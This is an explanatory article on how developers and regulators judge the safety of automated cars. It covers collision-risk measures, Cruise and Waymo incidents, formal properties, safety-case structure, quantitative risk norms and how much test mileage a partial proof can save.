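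FutureRisk calculates the time a driver needs from reaction time, closing speed and available braking. A neural network can then adjust that time by at most a factor of two. Luo and colleagues also trained a version without information on when emergency manoeuvres or collisions occurred. It was slightly better at recognising collisions (0.821), but its correlation with evasive action fell from 0.276 to 0.082. Predicting crashes and predicting near misses therefore seem to be partly different tasks, which weakens the case for using one as a substitute for the other.

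The learned score trained on everyday driving comes from Jiao, Calvert and colleagues' *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2025). Its low result may be partly because it was trained on data from real roads but tested in a simulator. All of these figures come from simulated collisions, so the association could be stronger or weaker on real roads.

### Where the measures are blind

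Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one 10 m behind the other. Their time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard 1 s later, they collide with a speed difference of about 22 km/h.

This is very common. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) analysed 745,540 video frames of cars following one another on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51% of them, the follower was no faster than the leader, so time to collision gave no warning. Laughter instead calculated what would happen if the leader suddenly braked, assuming the same braking and response time as in the example and that the follower kept accelerating until it responded. The cars would have collided in 14.7% of frames. Of the frames that a 1.5 s time-to-collision threshold classed as safe, 14.3% would still have ended in a collision.

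The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Laughter tried 27 combinations of braking and response time, and the share of apparently safe frames that would have ended in a collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%. The ranking of risky places also changed, with a median correlation of only 0.42 between the ranking under the central assumptions and the others. An engineer using such a ranking to exclude dangerous stretches from the operational design domain would exclude different stretches depending on how hard they assumed cars could brake. The places where a follower's acceleration made the difference between a collision and a near miss were more stable, with a median correlation of 0.71.

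The Nanjing recordings contain no crashes, so they can't show which ranking is right. Laughter instead tested the method in 4,200 simulated braking events. The method predicted collisions in 16.5% of them, but 30.2% ended in one because the simulated drivers braked more gently than the formula assumed. Nobody crashed in a pilot run with the simulator's default driver, because that driver keeps very long gaps. A developer who tested a car only among such drivers would learn little about rear-end crashes.

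Time to collision also ignores how easily a driver could steer clear. Suppose two pairs of cars are each 2 s from a collision, and the cars would overlap by 0.3 m in the first pair and 1.8 m in the second. Avoiding the first collision takes a sideways acceleration of only 0.15 m/s², while avoiding the second takes 0.9 m/s². *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) therefore proposes measuring risk by the smallest acceleration, in any direction, that would avoid the collision. But adding a dimension does not always help. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, a version of time to collision that allowed for turning scored 0.685, compared with 0.684 for one that did not.

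Counting collisions can also miss danger. One planner in the same study finished a four-second test without a collision, so the test counted it as safe. But when the test ended, the car was 3.4 m from another road user and closing at about 4 m/s, less than a second from a crash.

### A property that ends at the impact

The public documents on the following incidents don't mention either company having formally verified a property of its cars. The incidents therefore can't show that a proof failed, but they show which properties an engineer would have needed to verify.

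On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned:

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing; the robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph |
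| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 ft (6.6 m) ahead; it is doing 18.4 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 ft at up to 7.7 mph |

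The original stopping rule would not have prevented the first impact. Under its assumptions, a car needs 9.8 m to stop from 18.4 mph, and the robotaxi had 6.6 m. But the technical investigation found that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The rule, like the human reference drivers, can therefore excuse a crash that the car could have prevented. The robotaxi had also accelerated towards her while she was in its lane because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

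Rules about stopping in time do not cover what happened after the impact. Cruise's software used the type of collision to determine whether the car should stay where it was or pull over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and so tried to pull over. The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure.

A property for this moment needs one more temporal operator, "until", which requires one condition to hold until another becomes true:

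always( the car has stopped after touching something ⟹ it stays still until a remote operator confirms that its path is clear )

The wording "touching something" matters because a rule that covered only frontal impacts would not have applied after the software's mistake. Waiting would have caused little delay here, because remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. Koopman recommends a brief wait like this, even though the car may block traffic.

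### A duty that distance rules leave out

In the United States, drivers usually have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, because a child may run out from behind it. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop arm extended.

A car can do this without hitting anyone or coming too close to any vehicle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that no collisions occurred and that the systems for detecting and avoiding people worked normally as the cars went past. A monitor that checked only distances could have reported no problem on every one of these trips. The missing property is easy to write:

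always( a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out ⟹ the car does not pass it )

Waymo's software already included the duty to stop for school buses in some form, since the cars slowed or stopped for them. But another feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour.

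The cause was the order of priorities, as with the car stuck behind a cyclist. It appeared only when engineers changed a different part of the software, so to catch it they would have had to check the rule again with every release.

### Avoiding one risk by creating another

The feature that sent Waymo's cars past school buses addressed a real problem, since a stationary car satisfies the stopping rule even while an ambulance waits behind it. If a patient dies because the ambulance was delayed, the death doesn't appear in the robotaxi's crash statistics. Koopman reports that Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly obstructed traffic and emergency responders before the October 2023 crash, and suggests that criticism of these episodes may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly.

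An engineer could add a liveness property that requires the car to clear the lane within, say, 30 s of an emergency vehicle arriving. This property conflicts with the rule that a car must stay still after an impact, so someone has to rank the two. After a crash, staying still should take priority because a person may be under the car, but that ranking may be wrong in other situations.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars also drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. A closed lane may well be the emptiest one, so a planner that considers only nearby traffic can favour it. To exclude such a lane, the planner needs a rule about where the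 car may drive, in addition to one about avoiding collisions.

### An assumption that fails

On 12 January 2026, about two months after Waymo updated the software, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

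The car's behavior would have been sensible if the remote assistant's answer had been right. A proof about its planner could assume that the remote assistant identifies school buses correctly, but it would then not apply to this case. The post-crash rule for the Cruise robotaxi has the same weakness, because it relies on a remote operator to confirm that the path is clear. One remedy is to let a remote answer make the car more cautious, but never less cautious while its own sensors still suggest danger. The drawback is that the car would sometimes wait for a bus that has already switched off its lights.

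Eleven days later, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car struck and injured a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA opened an investigation. The stopping rule does not cover this situation. A stricter property would limit the car's speed wherever a parked vehicle could hide a child.

Assumptions about other vehicles also fail. In April 2023, Cruise recalled software in 300 vehicles because it could mispredict the movement of articulated buses and tractor-trailers, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), a summary of the recall record. A safe-distance proof that treats every vehicle as one rigid box would not apply to an articulated bus, because it bends.

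### Finding and closing the gaps

Developers can combine several properties so that one limits the harm when another fails. Waymo's remedy for the construction zones works this way. The updated software recognises the zones better and gives them more weight, but it also slows the car whenever it might be in one, which helps even if the car has already made the mistake. The comparison of safety measures gives some indirect support for combining indicators, since FutureRisk, which uses both physical formulas and learned judgements, was the best at recognising collisions. In Laughter's data, only about a third of the frames that the new measure ranked in the most dangerous tenth were also in the most dangerous tenth according to a version of time to collision that includes acceleration. Each measure therefore picks out situations that the other does not, although without crash data nobody can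 tell how many of them were actually dangerous.

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for missing properties before anyone is hurt. Engineers can take each command the software may give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to give it too early or too late. For the command "pull over after a collision", one answer is "when someone is under the car". The method depends on taking unlikely answers seriously. Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through an impact like the one in San Francisco, and the phrase "insane hypothetical" came up in the investigation. Koopman argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

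A rare hazard can still matter in a large fleet. Cruise estimated that its post-collision fault could lead to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation. At that pace, a fault with the same frequency would cause such a crash every 5 to 50 weeks.

When an incident reveals a gap, developers can change the software or restrict where the car drives. An empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded on 20 April 2026 by keeping its cars out of places and weather with a higher risk of flooded fast roads while it worked on a permanent fix. Such a restriction is quick to apply and easy to understand, but it protects the car only if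 the weather data and maps identify the flooded road in time.

The evidence that revision works is mixed. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the robotaxi stationary on 2 October 2023, but this shows only that the update handles the case that prompted it. Waymo restricted freeway driving after six of its cars entered planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and then improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. The seven cars in California drove between the cones a month later.

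The school-bus fix has the longest public record. Waymo finished installing it in November 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after that. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. At least one of them, the one involving the wrong answer in Austin, had a different cause from the one Waymo described in its recall, so the fix did not address every way the cars could break the rule.

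Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This suggests later changes helped, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. A better test would be to compare violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus before and after each software update. Waymo could probably calculate this from its driving records.

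## Placing a proof inside a safety case

A safety case is the structured argument that a car is safe enough for its stated use. In it, the manufacturer has to combine very different kinds of evidence, such as a count of school-bus violations, a brake test and a machine-checked proof. The UN proposal for countries under the 1998 agreement requires simulation, track tests and road tests as well as a documented safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). None of those tests is a proof, so a manufacturer that has a proof would present it in the safety case.

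### Claims, arguments and evidence

In their safety-case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes respond within half a second". Evidence is factual material, such as a test record. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "The car is adequately safe" is too vague for any test or proof to support directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can attach evidence to each. Any claim they leave unsupported becomes an assumption.

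Each division needs its own justification. An engineer who splits "safe in the operational design domain" into "safe by day" and "safe by night" has to show that the two together cover dusk. A proof can sometimes provide that justification.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, explains its shapes, which the table applies to a car that must avoid pedestrians:

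| Shape | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Goal, a claim that needs support | The model of the car never hits a pedestrian |
| Parallelogram | Strategy, the reason why lower goals or evidence are enough | Treat sensors, planner and brakes separately |
| Circle | Solution, a piece of evidence | The machine-checked proof |
| Rounded rectangle | Context, the setting in which a goal applies | The equations that describe the car |
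| Oval marked "A" | Assumption | Real pedestrians move as the model allows |
| Diamond | A goal that still lacks support | Attached to "the sensors behave as in the model" until someone tests them |

Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context. Krook insists on drawing the context because a proof has no meaning without the models it refers to. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, so a well-drawn diagram can still rest on a poor test.

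### From harm to a risk norm

The top goal of a safety case concerns harm, which regulators usually describe as unreasonable risk. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) replaces that phrase with a norm that sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. Each type of incident uses up part of these limits. If 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, ten collisions count as seven light injuries and three moderate ones. The total for each class, across all types of incident, must stay below its limit.

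Warg and colleagues define the incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to one, which avoids the impractical task of listing every dangerous situation. They doubt that proxies could serve as the top goals. Keeping to the speed limit might not reduce accidents, for example, and it would be hard to show that a set of such rules was complete. In their view, RSS may help a car meet the norm but cannot replace it, since it does not account for how often incidents happen or how severe they are. A proved property therefore belongs beneath a goal about injuries in the safety case.

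Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply this idea to pedestrians. They express severity as impact speed and set a minimum average time between impacts in each speed range. On urban roads where cars drive at 70 km/h, they assume that a pedestrian conflict (someone in the road whom the car must avoid) occurs once every 10,000 hours. Dividing 10,000 hours by the time in the norm gives the largest share of conflicts that may end in each kind of impact:

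| Impact speed | Minimum average time between impacts | Largest permitted share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 h | 10% |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1,000,000 h | 1% |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10,000,000 h | 0.1% |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100,000,000 h | 0.01% |
| Above 40 km/h | 1,000,000,000 h | 0.001% |

Suppose simulations of a finished car show that 5% of conflicts end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h when the car drives at 60 km/h on such a road. The average time between these impacts is 10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000 hours, a fifth of what the norm requires. The car must drive more slowly there, or its makers must improve it until only 1% of conflicts end in such an impact.

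The round numbers look like illustrations rather than limits a regulator could adopt, although Krook and colleagues suggest deriving real limits from Swedish injury statistics and an estimate of hours driven. The assumed frequency of conflicts matters just as much. They assume one conflict every 10 million hours on fast highways, so the norm for impacts at 10 to 20 km/h would hold even if every conflict ended in such an impact.

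### Removing the probability and putting it back

Engineers can't simulate the whole car until it is finished, and they must repeat the simulation whenever they change the car. Krook and colleagues want to turn the 1% limit into separate requirements for the sensors, the planner and the actuators (the brakes and engine), and to prove that these requirements are sufficient.

The proofs they have in mind have no room for a figure like 1%, because they show that something never happens. So the team drops the probability and takes an absolute property, "there are no impacts with pedestrians". In temporal logic this is simply always(no collision). The model has four parts:

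| Part | What the model assumes | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | It requests the hardest braking whenever the situation is not safe | Careful software development, and tests that feed it inputs and check its outputs |
| Sensors | They never report a pedestrian within range as more than ε metres too far away, or as behind the car when the person is ahead | Recorded sensor data |
| Actuators | The car's acceleration exceeds the requested value by at most δ | Tests of the car in motion |
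| Surroundings | The car does not reverse, and pedestrians move at a speed between 0 and 10 | None |

If all four assumptions hold throughout a conflict, the proof rules out an impact, so every impact must involve at least one broken assumption. If all four hold throughout at least 99% of conflicts, at most 1% of conflicts can end in an impact. A limit on the probability of an impact therefore becomes a limit on the probability that any assumption breaks during a conflict.

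The tolerances ε and δ make the budget achievable. Suppose the sensors may overstate the distance by up to 2 m and braking may fall up to 0.5 m/s² short of the requested 6 m/s². Under the stopping rule with a half-second response, a car at 50 km/h then needs a reported distance of about 26.5 m instead of 23 m. If the engineers allow for a sensor error of up to 4 m, the actual error will exceed the assumed limit less often, but the car will need about 28.5 m and must drive more cautiously.

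This division can save a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the sensor assumption fails in no more than 0.6% of conflicts, engineers need about 500 independent conflicts without a failure. If conflicts occur once every 10,000 hours, that would take five million hours of driving. But the assumption applies to every pedestrian within range, including people who never step into the road, so recordings of ordinary traffic can supply most of the cases. The recordings also remain useful after engineers change the planner. The saving is smaller if people in conflicts are harder to detect than people on the pavement. They may well be, since some run out from behind parked vans, and a hidden person within range counts as a sensor failure under this model.

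Krook and colleagues assume that a proof exists without supplying one. For the planner, they refer to a safety controller from *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022). Like other verified checkers, it replaces any unsafe acceleration that an unverified planner requests. Selvaraj and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that five versions of the controller never let the car exceed a given speed at or beyond a given point on the road. If that speed is zero, the car stops by that point. The proof attempts also exposed dangerous special cases created by small changes to the decision logic. The proofs concern a fixed point ahead of the car, so someone would still have to extend them to a pedestrian who may start walking at any moment.

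### Why the failure probabilities add up

The team sets the shares of the budget arbitrarily, making sure only that they do not exceed the total. Suppose the sensors may break their assumption in 0.6% of conflicts, the planner in 0.1% and the actuators in 0.3%. In 10,000 conflicts, that means at most 60, 10 and 30 failures. If no two failures ever coincide, they affect 100 conflicts. If they overlap as much as possible, for example because heavy rain blinds the cameras and also makes the road slippery, they affect only 60. Overlap can only lower the number of affected conflicts, so 1% is an upper limit however the failures are related. In symbols,

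P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Warg and colleagues hope to meet very strict targets with several redundant sensing systems, each of which meets a looser target. If each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If fog and dark clothing cause both to fail, the rate could be as high as one in 100.

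The budget is also stated in failures per conflict, whereas sensor tests often count failures per image. A three-second conflict at ten images a second contains 30 images. If 3 images in 1,000 break the assumption, as in the earlier example of a 2 m error bound, up to 9% of conflicts could contain at least one bad image. Because one bad image rarely matters, an engineer could rewrite the assumption to allow one and prove the property again.

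The most serious omission from the sum is the chance that a pedestrian moves faster than the proof assumes. Krook and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence for their assumption about pedestrian speed, yet they give it no share of the budget. They state the limit as 10, without a unit. A limit of 10 km/h would cover a jogger but not a teenager sprinting for a bus, while 10 m/s would cover almost everyone. If 2% of conflicts involved someone faster than the limit, the proof would not apply to those conflicts, and the argument for 1% would fail even with perfect sensors and brakes. The remedy is to measure how fast people enter the road and reserve part of the budget for those who exceed the limit.

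The sum also doesn't include the chance that the model itself leaves something out. The result in hours still depends on how often conflicts occur, and Warg and colleagues point out that this depends partly on how the car drives. If its driving doubles the number of conflicts, the same 1% gives 500,000 hours between impacts instead of a million.

### Fast impacts need a much smaller budget

A 1% budget meets the norm for impacts at 10 to 20 km/h, but the norm for impacts above 40 km/h permits only 0.001%. The proof rules out impacts while its assumptions hold, but it gives no information about impact speed when they fail. A car whose sensors never detect a pedestrian may not brake at all. Without further evidence about speed, an engineer has to treat any broken assumption as one that could cause an impact above 40 km/h. The total budget for this road then shrinks from one conflict in 100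 to one in 100,000.

Krook and colleagues say that the other speed ranges need analogous arguments but do not work them out. One could prove a weaker property from weaker assumptions. For example, a car at 50 km/h might start to respond when its sensors report a pedestrian 25 m away, with the same braking and response time as in the original stopping rule. If the reported distance is at most 2 m too long, the car stops in time. If it is 12 m too long, the pedestrian is only 13 m away, and the car hits them at just under 40 km/h. Proving that the car never hits a pedestrian at more than 40 km/h therefore requires a sensor error bound of 12 m, instead of the 2 m needed to prove that it stops in time. Errors above 12 m should be much rarer than errors above 2 m, although a completely missed pedestrian would violate both bounds.

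The smallest budget is also the hardest to support with tests. Showing a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent cases without a failure, compared with 300 for one in 100. The proof still saves work because engineers don't have to wait for 300,000 actual conflicts, but most of the remaining effort goes into perception.

### Where York's guidance puts a proof

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, offers a broader structure. Its top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. One branch covers operation inside the defined conditions, and another covers operation outside them, such as when a car strays onto a flooded road. The pedestrian example has no counterpart to the second branch. However, the York guidance leaves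 others to define "sufficiently safe", whereas a risk norm defines it numerically.

Within the defined conditions, engineers identify hazardous scenarios, describe how the system should operate to avoid them, and derive safety requirements for each level of the design. At each level, they can support a requirement with tests, a formal proof or both. In the pedestrian example, the proof instead shows that if the components meet their requirements, the whole car meets its own.

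Hawkins and colleagues require four supporting claims whenever a developer uses a proof. The second column of the table applies them to the pedestrian example:

| Claim | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| The property holds in the model | A completed proof |
| The property captures the intent of the requirement | That "no impacts" is enough, although it does not cover what the car does with a person already underneath it |
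| The model represents the system and its surroundings well enough | Tests of the sensors, planner and actuators, and measurements of how pedestrians move |
| The analysis is trustworthy | A record of who ran which tool, and of any problems they fixed |

Only the first claim is mathematical. Because the model's simplifications are hard to justify in a complex environment, the guidance recommends using formal methods with caution and always together with testing. Krook and colleagues improve the third claim by replacing "well enough" with a measurable limit on how often the model may be wrong.

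Car developers have not settled on either structure. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to decide whether its system is ready for the road, and says the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), an earlier account of Waymo's method, sorts acceptance criteria for driving behaviour partly by how severe a conflict could become, much as a risk norm does, and partly by the car's role in the conflict.

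*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying runtime monitors, reports few successful uses of formal evidence in safety-critical systems. It also stresses that human auditors must be able to understand and accept what such tools produce. Whether they do depends largely on how the developer words the result.

### Wording the claim

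A reader of the safety case should be able to tell which property the developer proved, on what model, under which assumptions, and which hazards remain. Suppose that a developer completes the pedestrian proof with a 2 m sensor tolerance and a 0.5 m/s² braking tolerance, reads the speed limit for pedestrians as 10 km/h, and finds in tests that the components stay within the 1% budget:

| Overclaim | Supported claim |
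|---|---|
| "We have mathematically proved that our car never hits a pedestrian." | "We have proved that our model of the car, for software version 4.2 on urban roads at up to 70 km/h, never hits a pedestrian. The proof assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 10 km/h, that the sensors place them no more than 2 m too far away, that the planner requests full braking whenever the situation is unsafe, and that braking falls no more than 0.5 m/s² short of the request. Tests indicate that the sensors, planner and actuators together break these assumptions in at most 1% of conflicts, counting hidden pedestrians as sensor failures. We have not yet measured how often pedestrians exceed 10 km/h. The claim does not cover cyclists, collisions from behind, or the car's behaviour after an impact." |

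The supported claim is not yet enough to meet the risk norm, even for impacts at 10 to 20 km/h, because fast pedestrians could use up the 1% budget for broken assumptions. If measurements show that fast pedestrians are rare enough to fit within that budget, and conflicts are as infrequent as assumed, the developer can claim to meet the norm for impacts below 20 km/h. Faster impacts would still need separate evidence. A claim of "99% safe" would also be too strong, because the 1% covers only broken assumptions during pedestrian conflicts.

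The longer wording also shows what would count against the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term defeater for a reason to doubt a claim, and recommend recording defeaters in the safety case so that reviewers can see how the developer answered them. A survey that found many people running into the road at 15 km/h would undermine support for the claim without showing that it was false. A crash in which every assumption held would contradict the claim, and the developer would have to look for an error in the proof or something missing from the model. A crash in which an assumption failed would not invalidate the proof, but the failure would count against the 1%. The budget therefore prevents a developer from dismissing crash after crash as the result of a broken assumption.

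The claim should name the software version because a proof can go out of date. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), safety cases traditionally just refer to a verification result, so a change to the system does not automatically trigger a new proof. The paper proposes generating the evidence from a model of the robot's software, which makes it easier to repeat the proof after a change. If version 4.3 introduced a change like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses, a reader could see from the claim that the proof and the tests covered only version 4.2.

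## How much confidence a partial proof adds

The pedestrian claim in the safety case concerns a model and a limit on how often its assumptions fail. An authority deciding whether to approve the car also wants to know how often it is likely to kill someone. Deaths per mile are so rare that estimating their rate from test driving takes a very long time. A proof can shorten the testing if it gives good reason, before the driving starts, to expect the car to be safe.

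### What mileage alone can show

Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, used this figure to work out how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. At the human rate, this chance falls to 5% after

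n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no worse than the human one. This means that a fleet with a worse rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, not that the cars have a 95% chance of being as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

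A record with no deaths is also the best case. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

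### Starting from prior confidence

RAND's calculation requires 275 million miles whether the car has a verified emergency-braking checker or no safety evidence at all. Bayesian inference can take the verification into account. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how safe the car is, and updates them with road-test results. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible fatality rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. When the road tests include few deaths or none, the parts of the prior that an assessor had to guess can determine the answer.

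*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this guesswork with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor chooses a goal ε, the fatality rate that the engineers tried to achieve, and states only the prior confidence θ, the probability before road testing that the car's true rate is ε or lower. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test drives.

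Suppose the assessor wants to show that the rate is no higher than p, and the cars drive n miles without a death. The worst prior then contains only two possible rates. If the car meets the goal, its rate is exactly ε and no better. If it misses the goal, its rate is just above p, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the tests and so revealed itself. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p is therefore at least

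θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate and ε to a hundredth of it. With θ = 0.9, the cars must drive 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. If 900 of 1,000 car designs met the goal and the other 100 were barely worse than human drivers, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones would have no deaths over that distance. A design picked at random from these 940 would have a 95% chance of being a good one.

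With θ = 0.1, only 100 of the 1,000 designs are good, and the cars need 476 million miles to rule out enough of the bad ones. The formula also gives the distances for other priors and goals:

| Prior confidence θ | Goal: 1/100 of the human rate | Goal: 1/10 of the human rate | Goal: half the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 million miles | 76 million | 137 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million | 159 million | 286 million |
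| 0.5 | 273 million | 300 million | 540 million |
| 0.1 | 476 million | 524 million | 943 million |

An assessor who is undecided about the strictest goal needs almost the same mileage as RAND calculated. One who starts with a θ of 0.95 needs no test driving, because the prior alone provides the required confidence. The method prevents the assessor from adding unjustified detail to the prior, but it cannot correct a θ that is too high.

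### From a proof to a prior

Zhao and colleagues expect strong priors to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify, such as a program that brings the car to a safe stop, rather than from the car's machine-learned software. They suggest looking at similar systems that engineers proved free of safety faults, and basing θ on the fraction that turned out to have none after long use. The assessor would lower that fraction to allow for doubts about the records, and could raise it if the new system also ran without failures in simulation.

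Automated cars have no such history, so the numbers in this illustration are hypothetical:

| Question | Chance that the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is the proof sound? | 0.98 |
| If so, do its assumptions hold often enough on the road? | 0.95 |
| If so, does the property cover the relevant harm? | 0.97 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a θ of about 0.90. They need not be independent, because each takes the earlier answers as given. If all three answers are yes, the car meets its goal. It might also meet the goal for other reasons, such as good driving by the unverified planner, so 0.90 is a minimum for the probability that it does.

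The 0.95 is the chance that broken assumptions are rare enough for the car to meet its fatality goal. It is different from the probability budget in the pedestrian example, which let the components break their assumptions in 1% of conflicts. A goal of a hundredth of the human rate allows one death in about 9.2 billion miles. If conflicts occur every 10,000 hours and the car averages 25 mph, a 1% budget allows one broken assumption every 25 million miles. The car would then meet its goal only if fewer than one in 360 broken assumptions killed someone.

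Small changes to the factors can noticeably change the required mileage. If the chance that the assumptions hold is 0.80 instead of 0.95, θ falls to 0.76 and the required mileage rises to about 166 million. If the chance is 0.50, the car needs about 282 million miles, slightly more than RAND's figure, which uses no prior.

No one can yet measure these factors well. Soundness is probably the easiest to assess, since proof assistants check every step and independent teams can repeat the work. To support the 0.95 with 95% confidence from past experience alone, an assessor would need about 59 comparable systems whose assumptions had all held often enough. Each system would also need to drive billions of miles to show that it met such a strict goal. On the last factor, developers have often discovered a missing property only after an incident, as they did with the pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi.

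The 0.97 looks too high, especially for a proof that the car never causes a crash, because RAND's rate includes every death, whoever was to blame. Waymo simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, but only 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the automated car were in the other driver's position in half of all fatal crashes, its fatality rate would still be about 9% of the human rate, nine times the strictest goal.

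A goal of a tenth of the human rate is easier to defend and, according to the table, adds only 7 million miles at θ = 0.9. An assessor who mainly wants to show that a car is no worse than human drivers may therefore do better with a modest goal and a well-supported θ. However, a modest goal also limits what the assessor can claim later.

### Three limits on the result

No amount of driving can support a claim that is better than the goal. The assessor has given no reason to think that the car is safer than ε, so the worst prior always assumes that it isn't. Even claims close to the goal take a great deal of driving. With θ = 0.9 and a goal of a hundredth of the human rate, the formula gives these distances:

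| Claim | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 69 million |
| At least 10 times safer | 762 million |
| At least 50 times safer | 6.9 billion |
| More than 100 times safer | No distance is enough |

A single death sharply raises the number of miles required. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor wants to show that the car's death rate is no more than 38% of the human rate. With θ = 0.9, this takes about 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.88 billion if one person does. For the claim that the car is no worse than human drivers, their formula gives about 69 million miles with no deaths and 1.56 billion with one.

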